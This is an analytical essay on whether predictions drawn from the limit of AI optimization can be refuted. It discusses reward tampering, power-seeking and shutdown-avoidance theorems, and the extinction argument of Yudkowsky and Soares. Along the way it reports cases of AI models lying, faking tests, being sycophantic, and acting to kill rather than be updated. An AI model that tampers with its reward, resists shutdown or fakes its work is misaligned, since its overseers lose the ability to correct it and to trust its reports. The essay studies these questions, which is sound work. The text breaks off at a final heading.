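# Can predictions from the limit of optimization be refuted, and how should they be scored?

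## Arguments from the limit of optimization and two complaints about them

Optimization-limit arguments are predictions about how trained AI systems will behave, based on how a system would behave if its designers could optimize it without bound. Writers on AI safety have used them to predict that capable systems will resist shutdown, gather resources, or take control of the signal that trains them. Nobody has built a perfectly optimized system for the kind of open-ended task these arguments concern, so applying the predictions to real systems requires a further claim about what training does on the way to the limit. Critics say that defenders state this claim so vaguely that no result could count against it.

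### Reward, policies and the optimum

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, and a grader scores the results with a number called the reward. The grader may be a few lines of code, a human rater or another model. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

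*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Its policy is a list of three yes-or-no choices, so there are eight possible policies. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen, for instance, earns 1 + 3 = 4. The optimal policy is the one that earns the most, which here is cleaning all three rooms, for 6. In longer tasks, rewards arrive over many steps, and the value of a policy is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

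Anyone can find the best of eight policies by checking them all. A language model has far too many possible policies for that, so training searches by sampling outputs and adjusting the network's parameters to favor those that score better. Skalse and colleagues therefore use "optimising" to mean a search that tends to move toward higher reward, whether or not it reaches a maximum, and they note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not optimal. Below, "optimization pressure" means how strongly training has selected a system for a high score on some stated measure.

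The argument from the limit then goes like this:

1. The optimal policy for a reward signal collects as much reward as any policy could, by whatever route yields it.
2. Training moves policies toward the optimum.
3. So enough training yields a system that pursues reward.

The claim about the optimal policy is true by definition, and the claim about training is roughly true as a tendency, but the conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that training gets close enough to the optimum for the optimum's peculiarities to appear. The second is that a policy that collects a lot of reward is pursuing reward, which is a claim about what drives its behaviour. The robot that cleans all three rooms earns 6 whether or not anything inside it represents that number.

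### An agent that intervenes in its own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the most explicit version of the argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. Under what they call the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. Under the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which falsifies the distal model. From then on, the plan that maximizes reward is to control what the camera sees.

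The danger comes from the agent's later efforts to protect the camera. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an account of the paper for a general audience, explains that more energy can always reduce the risk of something damaging the camera, whether an asteroid or a meddling human. A maximizer with a long horizon therefore has no reason to stop gathering energy once the camera is fairly safe, and it ends up competing with people for all usable energy.

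In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as humans do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
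4. Experiments that would tell the two models apart are cheap.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would gain it the power to secure its reward, and it can find one.
6. It can beat a less capable opponent, such as humanity, in any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen says that the argument pushes uncertainty about the future into these assumptions. That seems right, and most arguments of this type offer less. Some of the assumptions fail for particular systems. A chess program would violate the assumption about comparable plausibility, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would lose a lot by experimenting, since each experiment takes up much of the time that matters to it. Cohen has also deliberately designed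 an agent that does not plan in the way the argument requires. So the argument does not apply to everything that learns from reward. It also has no numerical threshold for "sufficiently advanced".

### Power-seeking as a theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a Markov decision process, a mathematical model with states, actions, and fixed probabilities for moving between states. They keep the environment the same, vary the reward function, and ask what the optimal policy does for most reward functions.

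In a toy case, an agent stands at a fork. Going left leads to one dead end, where it stays forever, and going right leads to a room where it can choose between two dead ends. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three dead ends. The highest reward is on the left in two of them and on the right in four, so going right is optimal for most arrangements. The general proof uses the same idea. If the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, each reward function that favours the smaller side can be matched with its own rearrangement that favours the larger side, so at least as many arrangements favour the larger side as the smaller.

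Their measure of power is the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, γ is the discount applied to each later step, R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, the dead end on the left scores 1/2 and the room on the right scores 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

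In models like this, shutdown is usually a state the agent cannot leave, so policies that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid it. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, dying closes off thousands of other outcomes, so the optimal player stays alive for most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own score.

The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the main conclusions to generalize, noting that researchers in the field aim to bring learned policies closer to optimal. This is the three-step argument's claim about training, and it has not been proved. The word "most" in the theorems also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, while real designers choose among them with some care. Thorstad (2024) makes this objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not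 show*. He also objects that people cite the theorems for the disempowerment of humanity, when they establish only tendencies to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Money would help him with many goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he has other goals too. These objections do not affect the proofs, but they weaken the case for using the theorems as forecasts.

A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), removed the reliance on optimality by considering any decision procedure that a change of setting can redirect from one outcome to another. For example, a rule with a dial numbered 1 to 6 might pick A if the dial reads 1 and B otherwise. This rule maximizes nothing, yet five of its six settings produce B. (The result does not apply to a rule that picks A regardless of the dial, because that rule is not retargetable.) If B stands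 for a larger set of outcomes, such as all the futures in which the agent survives, most settings lead there. The tendency therefore does not require a perfect optimizer, but it does require the settings that training produces to be spread out in roughly the way assumed in this count, which nobody has proved.

### Turner's objection

Also in 2022, Alex Turner, the lead author of the optimal-policy paper, published an essay arguing against inferring that a system trained on reward will pursue reward. He had in mind policy-gradient methods, which are common training methods that adjust the network directly toward actions that scored well. In these methods, the algorithm uses reward to decide how to change the network. Suppose a robot puts rubbish in a bin and gets a reward. The update strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about rubbish and bins. It strengthens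 computations about reward only if the robot was already running them and they contributed to the action. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea compared this to breeding dogs by choosing the best performer from each litter for many generations, which doesn't require any dog to learn that there is a contest.

An obvious reply is that training selects for high reward, so it must eventually select for systems that aim at reward. Turner answered that the same argument supports other aims equally well. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but few people pursue it as such.

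In the interview, Cohen answered the objection by arguing that an agent dropped into one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out from its observations what counts as success. Whatever it treats as evidence about its goal, such as the score on the screen, is something physical that it can interfere with. This reply is good for agents that keep learning their goal while they act, but weaker for a system that has finished training and no longer sees a score. Cohen also doubted that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. As for humans, he said evolution is slow and "isn't done with us".

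The dispute remains open. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad. Turner has given up one supporting argument, which assumed that a system early in reinforcement learning would have no concept of reward to reinforce. Language models have already been trained on text about reward by then. In 2025 he restated his view as predictions with explicit terms for settling them. His objection seems decisive against the three-step argument as a deduction, but the argument survives as an empirical forecast, which needs evidence.

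### Three behaviours called "reward hacking"

Much of the evidence people offer goes under the name "reward hacking", and the phrase covers behaviours that bear on the argument quite differently.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies another's homework to get a good mark. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner cares about all three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic earns the full reward but does only a third of what the owner wanted. A language model that hard-codes the answers to a programming test is doing the same sort of thing, and it need not have any notion of reward to do so.

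Reward tampering means changing the reward signal or the mechanism that produces it, for instance by interfering with a sensor or the memory register that stores the number. The robot would leave all the rooms dirty and write a 6 into the register. Cohen predicts this behaviour, and he dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that more careful designers could avoid the problem. In his thought experiment, the agent interferes with the camera even though the magic box correctly reports how good the world is.

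Tampering is hard to separate clearly from other reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if the environment's state records its effects. A model that is told to make a program run faster and overwrites the timer could count as either. The two may also be causally linked. The AI company Anthropic has studied, in a controlled setting, how specification gaming can develop into more concerning behaviour.

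A reward-seeking system acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. A reward-seeking robot might clean impeccably for years, and would skip the kitchen against its owner's request only if it came to believe that the grader ignored kitchens. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model that pursues the grader's judgment and a model that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The paper's method therefore changes a model's beliefs about the grader until the two goals would lead to different behaviour. Without some such intervention, even a thousand hard-coded test answers, each a case of specification gaming, are little evidence of whether the model is reward-seeking.

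### The two complaints

One complaint is that the argument cannot be refuted. When a trained system shows no sign of pursuing its reward signal, a defender can reply that it was not yet near the limit, and can say the same next year about a much stronger system. The published versions invite this reply. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* introduces the work of Cohen and colleagues as an analysis of AI that does not yet exist. Cohen allowed that the necessary level of capability might plausibly be 80 years off, though he thought this unlikely. He also doubted that weaker agents would show a milder form of the problem, since people would switch off a misbehaving agent before it could protect itself, so misbehaving would be a poor way to earn reward. On that view, one should expect decades of good behaviour beforehand. (Critics have brought a similar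 charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI would kill everyone.) Still, "not yet" is sometimes correct. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which measured reward and performance on the designers' true objective rose together for a while, until performance on the true objective suddenly collapsed. Anyone who stopped watching early would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Opponents of the argument have a similar reply available. Someone who explains away each new case of tampering as a habit the model picked up from stories about AI may be right about any one of them, but could say the same about every possible case.

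The other complaint is that the argument's supporters count only the cases that confirm it. Well-known examples include a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups and ignores the race, and a robot that places itself between the camera and the object it should grasp so that it seems to have grasped it. A long list of such examples can show that a behaviour happens, but not how often, because it omits the number of cases in which the behaviour could have appeared. Skalse and colleagues mention one study from 2022 that does include this number. The researchers tried flawed reward functions in several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings, but they had built the flawed rewards by hand, so five in nine is not the rate for ordinary training. Opponents can be just as selective. They can easily list game-playing programs that never touched their own scoring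 code, but most of those programs had no means of touching it, and Cohen's assumptions exempt chess programs anyway.

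## What must be added before a claim about the limit can be refuted

No experiment can refute the theorem of Turner and colleagues about optimal policies and shutdown. If someone trained ten thousand agents and every one allowed itself to be shut down, the proof would still be valid, and we should conclude that those agents were not optimal policies for the sort of rewards the theorem counts. An experiment can only bear on the further claim that the theorem describes trained systems. Confusing that forecast with the theorem leads defenders to treat the forecast as proven, and can lead critics to miss that a few additions would make it testable.

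The theorem can be true and the forecast false even when training has brought a system very close to the optimum. Suppose honest work earns an agent up to 100 points per task and tampering with the grader earns 100.01. The optimal policy tampers every time, but an agent that never tampers can earn 99.99% of the maximum. If tampering earned 1,000 points, an agent could reach 99.99% of the maximum only by tampering on nearly every task. How close a system must be to the optimum for the forecast to hold therefore depends on how many more points tampering earns than honest work.

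An empirical version of the argument must be about real systems as their training increases. Suppose a fixed set of tests puts reward in conflict with what a system's designers wanted, and let p(k) be the share of choices in which the system favours reward after k units of training. The forecast is that p(k) tends to 1 as k grows.

### What "tends to 1" allows

Written out in full, the forecast is:

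For every ε > 0 there is a K such that, for every k > K, p(k) > 1 − ε.

The forecast means that for any tolerance, say 5%, there is some amount of training K after which the share p stays above 95% for good. But K can be any size. If researchers measured p at every point up to k = n and found it close to zero throughout, the forecast could still be true, because K may be larger than n. Nor would finding 99% throughout establish the forecast, because p could drop to zero at the next step and stay there.

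Two made-up curves show how little an early measurement can reveal about the limit. The climbing curve, k/(k + 1,000,000), tends to 100% as k grows, while the plateau curve, 0.02k/(k + 10,000), never passes 2%.

| Units of training, k | Climbing curve | Plateau curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| 100,000 | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 91% | 2.0% |

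At k = 10,000 a researcher would need about four million test choices before the difference between the curves was even twice the typical sampling error. At k = 100,000, two hundred choices would do, since the climbing curve predicts about 18 that favour reward and the plateau curve about 4. Going back to an earlier point would also help: in 10,000 choices at k = 1,000, the curves predict about 10 and 18. (The two happen to cross just above k = 10,000, which makes that an especially bad place to look.)

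This assumes these are the only two candidates. A third curve could follow the plateau to k = 10,000,000 and then start to climb, and no measurement up to that point would distinguish it from the curve that stays flat.

Statisticians know this problem well, because much of their theory describes what happens as the sample size n goes to infinity. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes Lucien Le Cam's warning that such theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer gives the example of an estimator that returns 42 for every sample smaller than ten billion and uses a standard, sensible method otherwise. In the limit it is exactly as good as the sensible method, but it would return 42 for every sample anyone would use in practice.

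Geyer treats limit theorems as a heuristic that suggests a method, which the statistician then checks by simulation at the actual sample size. In one of his genetics examples, he found by checking that the limiting theory was slightly off for 500 related individuals and needed a correction, but not for 2,000. He also argues that sample size is often the wrong thing to look at. The standard results hold when a certain function of the data is nearly a parabola, and one can check that directly at any sample size. A defender of an optimization-limit argument could similarly name a property of the system itself, for example that it can predict its grader's scores better than its developers can, and forecast the behaviour of any system that has it.

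### What an endless record could settle

Formal learning theory, a branch of mathematics about which questions a stream of observations can answer, shows that the forecast may not be decidable even in the long run.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) defines a hypothesis as refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite set of observations will eventually contradict it, and as verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite set will eventually entail it. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. "All but finitely many swans are white" is neither, because any finite number of black swans could be the exceptions. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, point out that no finite series of annual reports from particle physicists could contradict either the claim that there are finitely many kinds of elementary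 particle or its denial.

Inquiry can still settle some of these questions in the limit, meaning that some method eventually reaches the right answer and keeps it, although nobody may know when that has happened. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. An ornithologist can guess one colour and switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other. Because there are only finitely many exceptions, the guess is eventually right and stays right. The method works because "all but finitely many swans are white" is equivalent to "at most one swan is black, or at most two, or at most three", and so on, where each claim in the list is refutable. According to a theorem in the encyclopedia, a reliable method exists exactly when every rival hypothesis can be written as a list like this.

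"p(k) tends to 1" does not break up in this way, even if p never falls. For any method that outputs yes or no after each measurement, we can build a curve on which it fails. The curve climbs toward 1, closing half of the remaining gap at each step, until the method outputs yes. The curve then stays flat until the method outputs no, and starts climbing again. If the method ever stops switching, its final answer is wrong for that curve. If it never stops, the curve does tend to 1, but the method never settles on yes.

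Fixing a level makes a claim about the limit easier to verify. If p never falls, one accurate reading above 90% verifies "p(k) eventually exceeds 90%". The claim is still not refutable, because a curve at 2% might still rise. To be refutable, it needs a deadline, as in "p(k) exceeds 90% by k = 5,000,000". This is the counterpart of "at most three swans are black", a stronger claim that can fail. When it fails, the defender can move on to "by k = 10,000,000", just as the ornithologist can move on to "at most four". That move isn't illogical, but a scorer should record a miss for the original claim and treat the replacement as a new prediction.

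### Bridging premises

A bridging premise is an added claim that connects behaviour in the limit to behaviour at a finite, stated amount of optimization. Four kinds are common, and they differ in how much they rule out. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training.

| Premise | Example | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | p(k) is at least k/(k + 1,000,000) | A share below 50% at k = 1,000,000 | Any faster rise |
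| Threshold | p(k) is above 50% from k = 5,000,000 on | A share of 50% or less in any model trained that long | Anything at all before then |
| Direction | p(k) never falls as k grows | A later checkpoint with a lower share than an earlier one | A curve that levels off at 2% |
| Range | The claim covers all language models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where they can edit their own tests | Dropping such a model from the count because it behaved well | Any result in other systems |

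A predicted rate is the easiest addition to refute, because every measurement tests it. It is also the hardest to justify, and no rate follows from the arguments of Cohen or of Turner and colleagues.

A threshold works only if researchers can measure k without looking at the behaviour they are trying to predict. If "enough optimization" just means the amount at which reward-seeking appears, the premise is true by definition. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, describes a similar problem with a respectable theory. Cosmologists assume that the universe is roughly uniform on a sufficiently large scale. Astronomers keep finding irregularities at the largest scales they can survey, and if space is infinite, a defender can always answer that the uniformity begins at a still larger scale. Specifying the scale would rule out that answer, and specifying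 k would do the same for the claim about optimization.

The direction premise is weak by itself, since the plateau curve rises forever but levels off. It is stronger when combined with a fixed level, as the previous argument showed, but it may well be false. The sudden collapses that Skalse and colleagues describe show that trends under optimization can reverse. A defender who adopts the premise can extrapolate from early checkpoints, but must then accept a sustained fall in p as a refutation.

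The range premise deals with a different escape, the claim that a system that did not behave as predicted was not a fair test. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue that adding "other things being equal" to a testable statement makes it untestable, at least when people mean the result as a plain statement of fact. A single F that is not G refutes "all Fs are Gs", but once the phrase is added, the statement can survive any number of them, because something was always unequal. Adding "given enough optimization, and in the right conditions" has the same effect. The remedy is to list the conditions beforehand, as Cohen did when he assumed that an agent loses little by experimenting on the source of its reward. An agent that would lose a lot then falls outside the range for a reason he gave in advance.

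The range also affects what a threshold means. "For every system there is an amount of training that suffices" is much weaker than "there is an amount of training that suffices for every system". The weaker statement lets each system have its own K, so good behaviour in one heavily trained model implies nothing about how much training would make another misbehave. *Less is Different* (Butterfield 2011), a paper on limits in physics, discusses an example where word order matters in the same way. A roulette wheel has alternating red and black arcs, and an unknown bias makes it more likely to stop in certain places. For any given limit on how sharply the bias varies around the wheel, enough arcs will bring the chance of red as close to one half as anyone likes. But no single number of arcs is enough for every wheel, because for any given number, some sufficiently jagged bias would make red nearly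 certain.

A premise about p(k) is a statement about probability even when it includes a number, and strictly speaking, no finite set of trials can contradict such a statement. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, addressed this problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) because it threatened to put much of physics outside science by his own standard. He proposed a rule that scientists should treat a probability statement as refuted when they can reproduce a result that it makes extremely improbable. Suppose a premise puts p at 10% or more at k = 100,000, and a test of 100 independent choices finds none that favour reward. If the premise is true, the chance of that result is at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If a second team gets the same result, scientists following Popper's rule should give up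 the premise. They still have to decide how improbable a result must be to count as a refutation, and they should do so before they see the data.

The same test gives much less support to the claim that the true rate is zero, because a rate of 3% would still produce no cases in 100 choices about one time in twenty. *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference*, which extends the learning theorists' classification to statistical hypotheses, argues more generally that inferring an exact value such as zero always goes beyond what the data can verify.

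### Which limit?

"More optimization" can mean training for longer on the same tasks, training on more data, training a larger model, or searching harder when the model is in use. These can have quite different effects on the same behaviour.

Search is the simplest case. Suppose a model produces an answer that exploits a flaw in the grader once in every thousand attempts, and the grader scores such answers above all others. A developer who samples n answers and keeps the top-scoring one will select an exploit with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for n = 100, 63% for n = 1,000 and over 99% for n = 5,000. This formula gives the rate at which the limit is approached, so nobody has to guess at K. But sampling doesn't change the model, so the formula doesn't predict what longer training would do to it. And if the model never produced the exploit, no amount of sampling would find it.

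When two quantities grow together, the phrase "in the limit" may not have a definite meaning. Suppose the share of choices favouring reward is k/(k + m), where k is the amount of training and m is the size of the model, in suitable units. The share approaches 1 if training increases while model size stays fixed, approaches 0 if model size increases while training stays fixed, and remains at one half if developers increase both but keep k and m equal. A defender and a critic of a claim about the limit could therefore both be right, each about a different limit. Since developers do increase both, a forecast is useful only if it includes how the two grow relative to each other.

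Butterfield's wheel is a more fortunate example. Henri Poincaré derived equal chances for red and black by letting the number of arcs grow. Eberhard Hopf later derived them by keeping the number of arcs fixed and letting the wheel spin faster. The two limits lead to the same conclusion but require different tests, and a casino with one wheel can carry out only Hopf's, by spinning it faster.

### Weak and quantitative versions of a claim about extinction

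Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, make this kind of distinction for a limit claim about human extinction. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their "extinction-level" version is the hypothesis that almost any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They examine the argument that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that an imperfect goal gives an agent reason to take the environment apart for resources, that enough of this would kill everyone, and that a sufficiently powerful agent would get round any restrictions. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

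They call it the weak version because extinction follows only in the limit of extreme optimization. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause harm, and how that amount depends on the goal and on other factors. They describe such a version without supplying one. (They do go on to list conditions that a formal model must meet to be informative about the weak one.)

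The weak version leaves open whether anyone could ever reach the necessary level of optimization, and Kovarik and colleagues intend it to be acceptable to someone sceptical of AI risk. Such a sceptic might think that the level for most goals is far beyond any machine people will build. This makes the weak version hard to test by experiment. A well-behaved system is no evidence against it, since nobody has pursued that system's goal to the extreme. An argument that some broad class of goals stays harmless however hard an agent pursues them would count against it. One harmless goal would not be enough, because the hypothesis covers only "virtually any" goal. Observations could contradict only the quantitative version, which is also the version that a forecast of extinction needs. People who cite the weak version as a reason to expect disaster from the next few generations of models have left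 out how much optimization the disaster would require.

### Behaviour that appears before the limit

Physicists rely on infinite limits to describe ordinary phenomena such as boiling. In the standard theory, a sharp transition of this kind occurs only in a system with infinitely many particles, yet water boils in a kettle that holds finitely many. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (Landsman, 2013) sets out two principles that philosophers have proposed for such cases. One, from John Earman, is that an effect is not physically genuine if it disappears when the idealization is removed. Applied to AI, this principle would rule out reward-seeking in any real system if systems pursue reward only after infinite training.

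Butterfield replies that a weaker form of the behaviour usually appears before the limit is reached, and that this weaker form is the physically real one. A roulette wheel would need infinitely many arcs to give exactly equal chances of red and black, but casinos get close enough to make a profit with about 50. He adds that all his models become unrealistic if pushed far enough. For example, a wheel with enough arcs would have arcs narrower than an atom. This doesn't matter in his examples because the behaviour appears long before the model breaks down. An optimization-limit argument also needs the behaviour to appear before its model breaks down. If its threshold required more energy than the Earth can supply, the argument could be sound and still irrelevant to any real machine.

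Whether anyone notices the weaker behaviour depends on what they measure. Butterfield uses a function that equals −1 below −1/N and +1 above 1/N, with a straight line joining the two. It has no jump for any finite N, but in the limit it jumps at zero. Checking for a jump therefore gives no warning, whereas the slope of the line equals N and so rises steadily as N grows. Magnets behave in much this way, flipping more abruptly the more atoms they contain. For AI, asking whether the system has seized control of its reward is like checking for a jump. The share p(k) might show a trend much sooner, and so might the amount of useful work a system will give up for a higher score.

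However, early signs are not guaranteed. Landsman separates whether one theory is the limit of another from whether large finite systems behave approximately as the limit theory predicts. Magnets, which fall within his subject, show why. A magnet settles into one direction although the laws governing it favour none. Standard arguments imply that no finite quantum system should do this, but real magnets are finite and do. Landsman's solution is that a system's sensitivity to tiny asymmetric disturbances grows exponentially with its size, so a large finite magnet already picks a direction. Connecting the limit to the real material therefore required a specific mechanism, involving disturbances that the idealized theory left out.

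Anyone who uses Butterfield's reply to defend an optimization-limit argument needs to describe a mechanism of this sort for training and say what the weaker behaviour would look like. Cohen cannot use the reply, since he expects no early signs. To make his version of the argument refutable, he would have to say how capable an agent must be before the good behaviour ends.

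## Whether a claim with no early test deserves less belief

Cohen expects no early signs of the behaviour he predicts, and a more famous warning about AI has drawn complaints for the same reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once such AIs are more powerful than humanity, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

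Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that this theory cannot be refuted. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence. But they argue that a theory about how training works should make predictions about current systems, and if its only predictions concern future superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them friendly, and then maintained that their views had been compatible with the results all along.

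The essay is not entirely consistent. It also argues that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch one doing so, even though millions of people use AI every day in situations that training never covered. If that is right, the theory does make a prediction about present systems, and the prediction is failing. Perhaps Barnett and colleagues mean that the natural version of the theory has failed and that its defenders have retreated to a version nobody can test. Those are separate criticisms, and only the failed prediction is evidence that any version of the theory is false.

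### Six observations for "alien drives"

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from existing systems. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that a friendly AI and one with stranger motives would both be helpful in ordinary use, so we need to look at unusual cases. They list six:

1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-propagating malware.
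2. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person, or at least acted out that choice, to avoid an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. One user reported that it apologized when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. Grok, a model from the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
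5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
6. Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their "alien drives" theory predicts these behaviours, unlike the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues argue that the same list fits a "human drives" theory better, because Hitler was a real person and all six behaviours are distinctly human. They add that the behaviours are rare.

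Both sides could be right, because they are comparing different pairs of theories. The six cases count against the view that niceness comes easily, whether the drives behind them are alien or human. But they are weak evidence about which of those two the drives are, because neither side said beforehand what its theory ruled out. Barnett and colleagues count a behaviour as human if some human has done it. By that standard, an AI that murdered millions to seize power would also confirm "human drives". S.K., who wrote a line-by-line reply to the essay, uses nearly the reverse standard, which makes any sufficiently odd behaviour alien. Grok turned into MechaHitler because of a badly written instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and S.K. says almost no ordinary human would respond to such an instruction that way.

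Yudkowsky and Soares have stranger examples that would have served them better. Their supplement mentions conversations between models that turn into gibberish, and terrible prose by GPT-5 that other models judge delightful. S.K. adds GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which led it to tell users to post about spirals online. It's hard to think of a human habit that these resemble. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite "jailbreaks", inputs that people craft to make a model ignore its rules. Barnett and colleagues answer that we have no reason to expect anyone to choose a superintelligence's inputs with such hostile intent. That is a reasonable answer about jailbreaks, but it doesn't apply to Grok. According to S.K., Grok's instruction came from an xAI employee trying to make it less left-wing.

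Some readers doubt that it matters whether an AI's preferences are alien or human. After a forum user reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues in January 2026, one commenter called alien preferences a red herring, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another replied that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on alien preferences, so anyone who drops them is making a new argument. The second commenter seems right about the book, but the first commenter's point means that even if AI has human drives, that would not show it is safe.

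### Friendly talk as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Developers train a chatbot until it says it is friendly, so that statement tells us little about what drives it. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could raise the same doubt about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but we rightly dismiss the second possibility unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

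The analogy leaves out the training. We know that coworkers seldom poison people, and nobody produced this one by discarding thousands of versions that failed to bring cookies. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that if a friendly system and one that merely plays a friendly part would both have learned to say the same things, we can't tell them apart by what they say. But this doesn't favour the sinister hypothesis. To support that, they rely on the claim that most goals compatible with playing a friendly part turn out badly when an AI pursues them hard. Thorstad criticized this sort of counting in the power-seeking theorems, because training does not pick goals evenly from all the possible ones.

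Models' behavior in situations that training didn't cover is better evidence than what they say, and both sides cite some of it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ChatGPT has fed users' delusions even though it can explain why doing so is harmful. Barnett and colleagues point to the millions of uneventful conversations. It would be unfair to count only one of these as evidence.

### Predicting the end without the path

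The book's introduction distinguishes hard calls from easy calls. Nobody can say what year a given technology will arrive, but some outcomes are easy to predict because nearly every route leads to them. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this distinction to the book's long story about an AI that destroys humanity. They say the story is not a prediction, because a particular path soon becomes improbable even if each step is plausible. Ten steps that are each 80% likely, for example, have a joint probability of about 11%, but the outcome can be more predictable than the path if many other paths also lead to it.

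In many real cases, we can predict the outcome without knowing how or when it will come about. An amateur who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is less than one in a billion billion.

In both examples, however, the prediction of the endpoint comes from a theory with a long record of success, and the same theory also implies what should happen earlier. Half of a large sample of those atoms should be left after one minute and a quarter after two. The chess program should usually be ahead well before checkmate. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month, though not what colour it will be. So it is fair to excuse Yudkowsky and Soares from predicting which company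 will build a superintelligence, or how, but they should still predict what their own theory of training implies about earlier models.

A few endpoint predictions had no such milestones. People inferred from watching birds that human flight was possible, centuries before any machine flew. But that is a modest claim, comparable to saying that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, which many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book accept. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nearly every path ends in extinction. The alternative branches in their story can illustrate this claim but can't establish it, because they chose the branches.

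### The gap between before and after

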